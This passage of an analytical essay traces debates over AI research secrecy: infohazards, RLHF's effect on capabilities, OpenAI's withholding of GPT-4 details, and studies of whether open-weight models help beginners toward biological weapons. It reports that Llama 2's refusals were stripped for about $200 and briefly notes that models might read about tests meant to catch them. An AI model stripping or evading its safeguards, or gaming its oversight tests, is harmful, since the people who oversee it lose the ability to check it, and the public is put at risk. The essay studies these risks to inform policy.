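- machine learning researchers don't already know about it;
- it has no value for safety.

### How defenders of secrecy replied

The most useful reply accepted much of Millidge's description but rejected his test. On this view, if AGI requires a new kind of system, the important ideas will not work at scale when they first appear. Early rockets performed worse than aeroplanes, and a researcher who had worked out one component could not have shown that it outperformed anything. A partial explanation of how the human brain learns might likewise show no improvement over existing systems and still bring AGI closer.

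The same critic preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would soon find and publish the idea themselves. If so, a safety researcher can work on something else until the idea is public, then use it. Waiting does little harm if there is other useful work to do, and none if the idea was wrong.

Others disputed the claim about lone geniuses. Information theory came largely from one person, Claude Shannon, and his colleagues then spent decades applying it. If AI still needs a few compact insights of that kind, a small group might find one and be right to keep it quiet. Readers argued over whether someone else would soon have done Shannon's work, but didn't settle the question. A simpler reply is that secrecy can make sense even without lone geniuses. The more progress depends on large numbers of people, the less a small group can do with a dangerous idea, and the more it achieves by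 withholding the idea from everyone else.

Defenders also pointed out that alignment researchers are in a race. One reader estimated that there were 10 to 100 times as many capabilities researchers as alignment researchers, and suggested asking whether silence would delay capabilities longer than it would delay alignment. That is a better question than whether an idea is hazardous, but few people can make the forecast needed to answer it.

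Millidge relied on his own experience and gave no count of false alarms. His critics did not list hazards that secrecy had contained, and perhaps could not have without revealing them. Their views are compatible, because some ideas can be real hazards even if most ideas labeled hazardous are harmless. If both are right, a researcher should check the literature and consult an outsider before keeping an idea secret for long. Conjecture's procedure for new projects did not explicitly require either step.

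### Did human-feedback training speed up AI?

The case for withholding safety research depends on how much that research speeds up capabilities. Researchers have argued most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

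RLHF clearly makes models more useful. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* recommended the method even to people interested only in capabilities, because a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as one with 175 billion. However, making models more useful does not necessarily speed up the whole field.

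In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF. He thought developers could have got nearly the same commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. He argued that avoiding it would have hidden what models could do and led to a more abrupt jump later, and would have prevented safety researchers from studying its failures on real systems. He guessed that his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

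In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved significantly, and that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it available to many more people.

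Their disagreement shrank when they defined their terms. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was then probably happy to accept the figure, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. Another participant thought the investment total was inflated. These estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, and Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which by his estimate would be at least four to eight weeks.

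Habryka saw further evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users in February 2023. One commentator guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, its behaviour suggested that imitating examples was a poor substitute for RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, but nobody in the discussion had a controlled comparison.

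RLHF produced real spillover, but estimates of how much it sped up the arrival of AGI are informed guesses that range from days to a few months. They also leave out the competitors that ChatGPT brought in, which worried Habryka as much as speed did. Christiano thought the better argument against his record was that safety-minded people had helped train large language models at all.

Under Conjecture's policy, the 2017 project would probably have started as a secret, because it could conceivably advance capabilities. But it would not have counted as a hazard under Millidge's test, since it was meant for safety and did not yet work at scale.

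### Interpretability findings in new model designs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations a trained network performs. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again.

That December, machine learning researchers published H3, an alternative to attention, which most language models use to relate the words of a text to one another. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, pointed out that the H3 paper credited the work on induction heads as an inspiration, as did a later paper on a design called Hyena. For a text of length n, the computation required grows in proportion to n² with attention and n log n with H3. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 would therefore multiply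 this part of the computation by 100 with attention, but only by about 13 with H3.

The link between the safety paper and the new designs is well documented, but its practical effect is much less certain. One commenter on the case study knew of no advance from interpretability that had contributed to the best models or kept working at larger scale. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose their advantage as the networks grow. H3's designers might also have arrived at the same idea another way.

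Another commenter replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and that far more papers used it for capabilities. This commenter could name only one new alignment method, activation addition, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal signals. Other commenters mentioned a closely related technique from interpretability work on a model trained to play the board game Othello.

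Later evidence for spillover is stronger. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that study concerned attention sinks, which are positions in a text that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their content. But the essay describes work across the whole field, much of it informal. It supports the claim that understanding a model helps people improve it, but provides little evidence of how much safety researchers in particular have contributed.

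### Whether to publish interpretability work

H3 prompted Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to ask other researchers whether to publish interpretability work. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023), they concluded that it depends on the result. Finding one more example of a known mechanism carries very little risk, while a fundamental insight into how networks work could lead to better designs. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. An intermediate option is to post on an alignment forum, which reaches fewer capabilities researchers than a preprint or conference paper.

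Hobbhahn and Chan also warned against being reassured by past experience. They expected interpretability to help capabilities roughly in proportion to how well it works, and it did not yet work well. A few results probably account for most of the benefit and harm, so five harmless publications are weak evidence about a sixth that is much more important.

Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, wanted a large, thriving field and thought that worrying about indirect effects would paralyse it. He thought a researcher whose result would do net harm should usually have chosen a different project. He told newcomers to stop worrying, because a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to produce a dangerous discovery. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, similarly suggested that researchers often avoid work that is too risky to publish.

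Lucius Bushnaq expected that reliable alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand. That understanding would probably also reveal much better designs, so he wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Nate Soares of MIRI said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would create a large community that shared its work internally and kept it from everyone else. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* admired Anthropic's work on the inner workings of language models but thought publishing it had been harmful, and preferred to recruit people through invitation-only workshops. Nanda was surprised that anyone saw so little benefit in attracting many more researchers to the subject.

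Nanda's position has the better support for most current work, since outsiders have found errors that the original researchers missed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that nobody could compare them because their methods were inconsistent. If the first two teams had shared their results only within separate trusted circles, each might never have learned that its conclusion was incomplete.

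The case for secrecy is stronger for some descriptions of how AI might misbehave. Hobbhahn and Chan had mentioned in 2023 that future models might read about the tests meant to catch them. *Consider keeping your threat models private* raises the related danger that a public description of a new kind of harmful behaviour will probably end up in models' training data. One response is to share such descriptions only with people who can act on them. But the post acknowledges that researchers outside the main labs would then know less about the risks the leading groups take most seriously, and would find it harder to do useful work on them.

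## OpenAI's refusal to describe GPT-4 in 2023

Unlike most of the alignment researchers who argued about infohazards in 2022 and 2023, OpenAI had a product to sell. It had turned itself into a "capped-profit" company, raised billions of dollars, mainly from Microsoft, and become famous with ChatGPT. On 14 March 2023 it announced a stronger model, GPT-4, and sold access to it without describing how it had built the model. In 2019 it had done the reverse with GPT-2, describing how it built the model but withholding the largest version.

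### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes about a hundred pages to exam results, benchmark scores, known weaknesses and safety tests, but only a few lines to the model itself. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also did not disclose the carbon footprint, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*.

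OpenAI was more forthcoming about scaling, though it hid the scale. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI trained small models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the loss that no amount of computing would remove, and a and b are constants (b is negative, so the loss falls as C grows). The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. But OpenAI plotted computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Writing C₀ for GPT-4's total and x for that fraction turns the formula into L = (aC₀ᵇ)xᵇ + c. A rival could estimate b and c from the chart and so learn how quickly more computing pays off, but could not recover C₀, which would have shown what the result cost.

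Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, told Kahn that the company was secretive primarily because it did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become important as models grew more capable. In an interview with The Verge, which Vincent reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Asked why OpenAI had given up its earlier openness, he answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He thought that if AGI was going to be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

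OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others, so people soon joked about the company's name. Fortune (2023) quoted a German start-up's co-founder, who wanted to ask whether OpenAI would consider changing it.

### Is a report without methods science?

William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that a business may keep its methods secret, but he objected to OpenAI presenting the result as a research paper, which he thought set a bad precedent. His objection was consistent with the standards of the researchers surveyed in 2019, who on average thought authors should almost always share their detailed methods.

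A month after GPT-4's release, Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle language), argued on methodological grounds that science cannot meaningfully study closed models at all. She wrote *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023) mainly for junior researchers, with help from nine colleagues.

When GPT-4 launched, it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. Kahn asked how OpenAI had done it, and Sutskever replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Jakub Pachocki, then a member of the technical staff, credited a larger model and more data. Ryan Lowe, who had defended OpenAI over GPT-2 as a student and now co-led its alignment team, described human feedback, extra examples of accurate answers and conversations that GPT-4 had generated. These explanations may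 all be true, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much each factor contributed, which is what another researcher would most want to know.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the credit assignment problem. A commercial chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools, so a researcher who sees only the answers cannot attribute them to the model. They take a milder view than Rogers and accept closed models for proving that some AI system can do a task, or for producing solutions that people can verify independently. Closed models cannot be used to study a network's internal mechanisms, which requires the weights.

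*The Use of Open Models in Research*, by Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, compares more than 250 publications whose methods required access to model weights with more than 130 that used closed models. So scientists learn from closed models too, but mostly about what the models do and much less about why.

### Scores that outsiders cannot check

A benchmark score is misleading if the model saw the questions during training. Researchers call this contamination, and the direct way to find it is to search the training data. Rachith Aiyappa and colleagues argued in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?* (2023) that contamination was virtually impossible to verify for closed models.

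OpenAI scored GPT-4 on exams with and without the questions the model had seen in training, and reported the lower score. It also discovered that parts of the BIG-bench benchmark had accidentally got into the training data, and dropped that benchmark from its results. These checks are to OpenAI's credit, but they also show that test material in the training data was a real problem, and that readers depended on the company to notice it.

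One alternative is to use questions written after the training data ends. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide for language researchers, recommends this but cautions that nobody outside the company can verify the date. OpenAI said most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021 but added in a footnote that a small amount was more recent. Testers could not find out whether the more recent data included a particular exam.

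Researchers could also contaminate a closed model by testing it. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared them with OpenAI's policy on using customers' data. They calculated that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in a year. OpenAI could have trained on these samples, but outsiders can't establish whether it did.

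A plausible benchmark score is poor evidence that a model was not trained on the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a set of French and English models with open training data, including one version deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. That version matched the scores of leading models without drastically exceeding them. The paper stresses that this does not imply anyone else had cheated.

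### Baselines that change or disappear

A baseline is an existing system against which researchers compare a new one. Reviewers often ask for a comparison with the best available model, which in 2023 usually meant GPT-4. Rogers proposed that reviewers should not require any closed and irreproducible model as a baseline, though authors could still choose to include one.

A company can change a closed model without changing its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of the GPT-3.5 versions tested have since been withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the work. Reporting the version and the date helps readers see when two results aren't comparable, but it doesn't let them rerun a test on a withdrawn model.

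Rogers's rule can leave readers unaware that a method that beats every open model is still far worse than a commercial product. The rule is still sensible as long as authors may voluntarily compare their methods with closed models. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for the main computational linguistics conferences, adopted guidance that reviewers should not ask for closed baselines. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no other research venue with a policy on studying closed models.

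Companies could solve much of this without disclosing how they train their models. They could let researchers select an exact version, promise to keep it available for a reasonable period, and offer some assurance that they had not altered it. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three.

### Was safety a cover for trade secrecy?

Whittlestone and Ovadya had warned in 2019 that labs might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 looked like an example. MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) called the model OpenAI's most secretive release and said it completed the company's transition from nonprofit lab to for-profit technology firm. Others suspected a legal motive, since developers of image generators were already facing lawsuits over copyrighted training material. Sutskever told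 Vincent that training data "is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material.

OpenAI put competition before safety in its own report, and its chief scientist confirmed that order. A company trying to disguise a commercial motive would be unlikely to do that, so "cover" is not quite the right word. A fairer criticism is that safety had little influence on the decision in 2023. People have since made the same charge against Anthropic over Claude Mythos, and it would help to be able to test it without relying on an executive's candor.

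One approach is to ask who could have used the missing information.

| Item | Someone misusing GPT-4 | A rival developer | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and computing power | Almost no use | Shows the budget required | Needed for fair comparisons and energy estimates |
| Training data | Little use | Shows what to collect | Needed to find contamination and gaps |
| Training method | Little use without a huge budget | Saves many failed experiments | Needed to explain the results |
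| Weights | Very useful, since safeguards can be removed | Very useful | Needed to study the mechanisms |
| Access to the running model | Useful, within the safeguards | Some use | Enough for tests of behaviour |

OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld its weights and technical details such as the number of parameters. A person who wanted help with a phishing campaign or a poison needed a working model and a way around its safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledged that such ways still existed. Knowing the number of parameters would not have helped. Withholding the weights did protect against misuse, but hardly any critics were asking OpenAI to release them. The rest of the secrecy mainly kept information from organisations rich enough to build their own GPT-4, which included Google and possibly hostile governments.

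The best reply to the critics is that slowing rivals can also be a safety aim. Publishing GPT-4's methods would have sped up OpenAI's rivals and so, by Bostrom's argument about races, left OpenAI less time for testing. OpenAI did use some of its lead for safety work. According to Lowe, it worked on GPT-4 for about six months after the main training to make it safer and easier to use. Ease of use is a commercial aim, so the six months are only partial evidence that OpenAI used its lead for safety.

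The argument is weaker because OpenAI was not avoiding a race in other ways. It launched a product that showed investors and competitors what was possible, and it told them that small experiments could reliably predict the performance of a very large model. Companies deciding whether to spend heavily on training may have found this more encouraging than a list of hyperparameters (the settings of a training run).

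Secrecy also created safety problems. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI said people could not predict where GPT-4 would fail without knowing its training data, and compared it to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. Falcon asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose.

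### What a safety motive would look like

A developer that withheld information only for safety would presumably sort the details by danger and explain each decision, as conferences ask authors to do. OpenAI instead covered everything from the dataset to the hardware in one sentence. Such a developer would presumably also publish details once they stopped being dangerous, for instance after other groups had released equally capable models. Yet three years after GPT-4, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that very little was known about the design and training of GPT, Gemini or Claude.

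Such a developer would publish its safety methods even if rivals could use them. OpenAI did this fairly well. It explained how it used GPT-4 itself to judge whether an answer was a proper refusal and fed those judgements back into training, and it described tests by more than 50 outside experts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of the GPT models, credits the GPT-4 report with setting a pattern for the industry by presenting capabilities, safety disclosures and limitations together.

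OpenAI also promised to give technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It made some progress in that direction in 2025, when it answered an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. But they helped METR judge one model's risks, which is a narrower task than advising OpenAI on whether its secrecy was justified.

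Confidential review has its own difficulties. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that a developer could train on, and that existing arrangements rarely protect them. Until developers have a safe way to open their files, their reluctance to do so is weak evidence of bad faith.

Jess Whittlestone, who by 2023 was head of AI policy at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good but that individual companies shouldn't be making these decisions. She wanted independent third parties to examine the risks. That would also make a company's motives less important, because an outside body could approve secrecy only when it protects the public and not just sales.

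### Publication since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, roughly measures how much AI developers disclosed after GPT-4's release. It awards each developer up to 100 points for information about its data, computing power, models, and the models' use and effects.

| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | OpenAI |
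|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 48 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 95 (IBM) | 35 |

Scores rose in 2024 largely because the researchers began asking companies for information instead of searching for it themselves. The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the index had new questions and covered a different group of companies. Still, Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Training data and computing power were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Meta's low score shows that a developer can let anyone download a model's weights while explaining little about how it made them. IBM scored 95, so a company can sell models and still be open about them, although IBM had less of a lead to protect than OpenAI.

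Google DeepMind, long one of the field's most open publishers, also became more careful about what it published. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the company had tightened its internal review and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. One current researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the Transformer paper, which Google researchers released in 2017 and which GPT-4 was built on.

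Over the same years, companies wrote more about risk. GPT-4's technical report came with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It covered subjects such as disinformation and cybersecurity. By 2026 system cards could include surveys of a company's own staff. METR (2026) drew on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Employees also estimated it made them around four times as productive, a figure that both Anthropic and METR treated with great caution. Outsiders need this kind of evidence to judge how dangerous a model is, but it doesn't enable them to rebuild the model, check its data or explain its abilities, and Michaelov was still complaining about missing information in 2026.

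### OpenAI publishes its loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, meaning how well they predicted text before any fine-tuning. Pachocki, who had led the pretraining of GPT-4 and was by then chief scientist, admitted that the figures would give rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI was now citing safety as a reason for disclosure, after citing it as a reason for secrecy in 2023. Because the disclosure put OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage, it is much better evidence of a real safety motive than withholding could be.

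Like the test in the GPT-4 report, this one measured how well models predicted OpenAI's own code, but this time outsiders could compare 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-5.2 had scored little better than GPT-4, a model from almost three years earlier. He inferred that most of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later stages of training, which would have been valuable information to a competitor in 2024.

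Raschka (2026) called the disclosure "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Mowshowitz also praised it, with reservations. The figures cover only the first stage of training, and differences in data and in how models divide up text make it hard to compare companies. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the test consists of OpenAI's private code. Publishing the code would let others repeat the measurement, but future models might then train on it, which would contaminate the test.

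Anthropic released its own loss figures within two weeks, but the architecture of the newest models stayed secret. On 5 December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) used a press report as its source on the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

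## The dispute over open weights and biological weapons since 2023

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, but in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the weights of its language model Llama 2. Meta had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, yet within two days people had posted a small version that no longer refused. Some biosecurity researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would help people make biological weapons. Supporters and opponents of open weights have argued ever since about what would count as evidence for that claim.

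### Two public positions

In autumn 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, published the best-known case for caution, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least initially, partly because they could help people develop biological weapons. In a footnote, they said they were not claiming that existing models were already too risky. They wanted developers to assess each model, be willing to withhold its weights, and look for other ways to get the benefits of openness.

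Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October, the day before a British government summit on AI safety. The signatories accepted that open models carry risks, but said that closed ones do too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Mozilla among those who expect open weights to help research, competition and transparency.

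These positions conflict less than they seem to. GovAI was writing mainly about future models, while defenders of open weights often replied that a chatbot that provides no more information than a library can't cause a global disaster. This exasperated some safety researchers, who had not said that it could. But the defenders could fairly complain that GovAI was recommending what developers and governments should do soon, based on factual claims about models that might be many years away.

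### An exercise with no comparison group

The most disputed experiment appeared in the same weeks. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology. The participants played terrorists who openly sought a historical pandemic virus. They spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama 2, Meta's original release and one that others had modified to answer everything, and could also search the web.

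The original model nearly always refused overtly malicious requests, while the modified one nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained all the information on the researchers' checklist, though one came very close. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, compared with perhaps $3 million to $6 million to train such a model. Gopal and colleagues concluded that no safeguard would survive the release of a model's weights, and that future models would be capable enough for this to matter. They proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to protect them, liable for any resulting catastrophe, and requiring them to carry insurance.

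A pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, replied in *Propaganda or Science* that the exercise had no control group using only a search engine. The researchers had compiled their checklist from public sources, so an expert could evidently find everything without a model. Nobody knew how much a beginner could find that way, so the exercise couldn't show what the model had added. No result could have shown that open models were harmless, because participants were bound to learn something from a model that answered their questions.

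1a3orn began with GovAI's paper and followed up all its citations on biological risk. Many led back to a classroom exercise without a comparison group, or to statements by Anthropic about tests whose data the company had not published. Open Philanthropy had funded GovAI and several of the groups it cited, and 1a3orn suspected that the funder was paying for a conclusion. A reader who worked for another grantee replied that Open Philanthropy rarely told them what to study. 1a3orn had argued that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons, using a paper by a researcher at an institute that Open Philanthropy had also funded.

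One of the experimenters conceded the main criticism, that the exercise did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk. The team had discussed including a search-engine group beforehand and decided against it. The experimenter still defended the conclusion about future models, arguing that people use a language model as a cheap tutor, even for facts they could have looked up. On this argument, anyone sure that such a tutor would be useless to a terrorist should be willing to bet that it would also be useless to drug companies.

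1a3orn made the best point in the exchange by replying that most of what a beginner asks a tutor sounds innocent, so a closed model with good safeguards will answer it too. If the danger lies in ordinary laboratory questions, withholding weights does little to reduce it. The experimenter thought that checking users' identities, together with safeguards on closed models, would still remove a good part of the risk, but neither had data on how large that part was.

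### The controlled studies of early 2024

In January 2024 two organisations published studies that did have comparison groups. RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people in teams to plan a biological attack. Some teams had the internet and one of two language models, while others had only the internet. Experts judged whether the plans could work. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than those without a model, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models still had their safeguards, and participants complained of refusals, so the study provided little evidence about open models whose safeguards had been removed.

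OpenAI avoided that problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and again gave only some of them the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with the model scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with the model scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were not statistically significant either.

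Defenders of open weights could now cite two controlled studies that had found no clear effect. However, a statistically insignificant result does not rule out a real effect, especially in a small study. Both studies dealt with written plans and answers, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested.

### What the later trials found

By 2025 developers were reporting larger effects. Anthropic found that its models helped beginners to plan, although even the best plan in one trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Such results contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The trials were small, some with eight to ten people.

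Two much larger studies came out in February 2026, and they seem at first to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people without a background in biology difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without models on three of the four tests with expert scores available. The models alone often scored higher than the participants using them, so people were not getting the most out of the models.

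In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading closed models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, which was the study's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without.

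This is the best-designed study in the dispute, but low completion rates limit what it can show. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have a large effect on beginners, but a modest one is quite possible.

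Many readers attributed the gap between the two studies to tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people get from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong one, and some others had used the wrong method. Only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of those succeeded.

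So the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) suggested by the earlier count. The models had given much of the bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though this doesn't prove that a new trial would find a large effect, because the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench as well.

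Experts may be a greater concern than beginners, since they have less left to learn. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise when they used a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although no plan was fully workable. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On 322 practical virology questions, the more recent version outscored every human expert who had taken the test. Both versions usually redirected dangerous requests towards safer alternatives, but SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could bypass the models' safeguards.

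The claim that AI models give no more help than a search engine was reasonable in early 2024, but it is now wrong for work on a computer and uncertain for work in a laboratory. Most of this evidence comes from closed models, however. None of these trials compared beginners using a downloaded model with beginners using a closed one, which is the comparison needed to decide whether to release weights. Governments have not supplied this evidence either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports British and American tests of that open-weight model in July 2026, covers hacking but not biology.

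### Marginal risk, step by step

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out what a complete argument would need. They adapted a method from computer security to estimate marginal risk in six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and third, the defences against it. Fourth, the analyst assesses what open models add to that risk, compared with the internet or with closed models. The analyst then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

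They used the steps to score seven studies of different dangers and found six incomplete. The table gives their scores for the 2023 exercise with Llama 2, followed by an assessment as of the end of 2026.

| Step | Score for Gopal and colleagues | The case in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Untrained people with a modified model; experts also gain from models |
| Existing risk | Absent | Rare so far: 36 of 209,706 attacks in one database covering 50 years |
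| Existing defences | Partial | Controls on materials, some immunity, lack of laboratory skill |
| Added risk from open weights | Absent | Large gains from models on computer tasks, uncertain ones in the laboratory; no direct test of open against closed |
| Ease of new defences | Absent | Developers can filter training data and suppliers can check orders; nobody can recall released weights |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Absent | How fast models improve, and whether open ones stay only months behind |

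Several of these entries are disputed. Past attacks provide little evidence about a rare event that could kill millions. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that attackers' inexperience offers little protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

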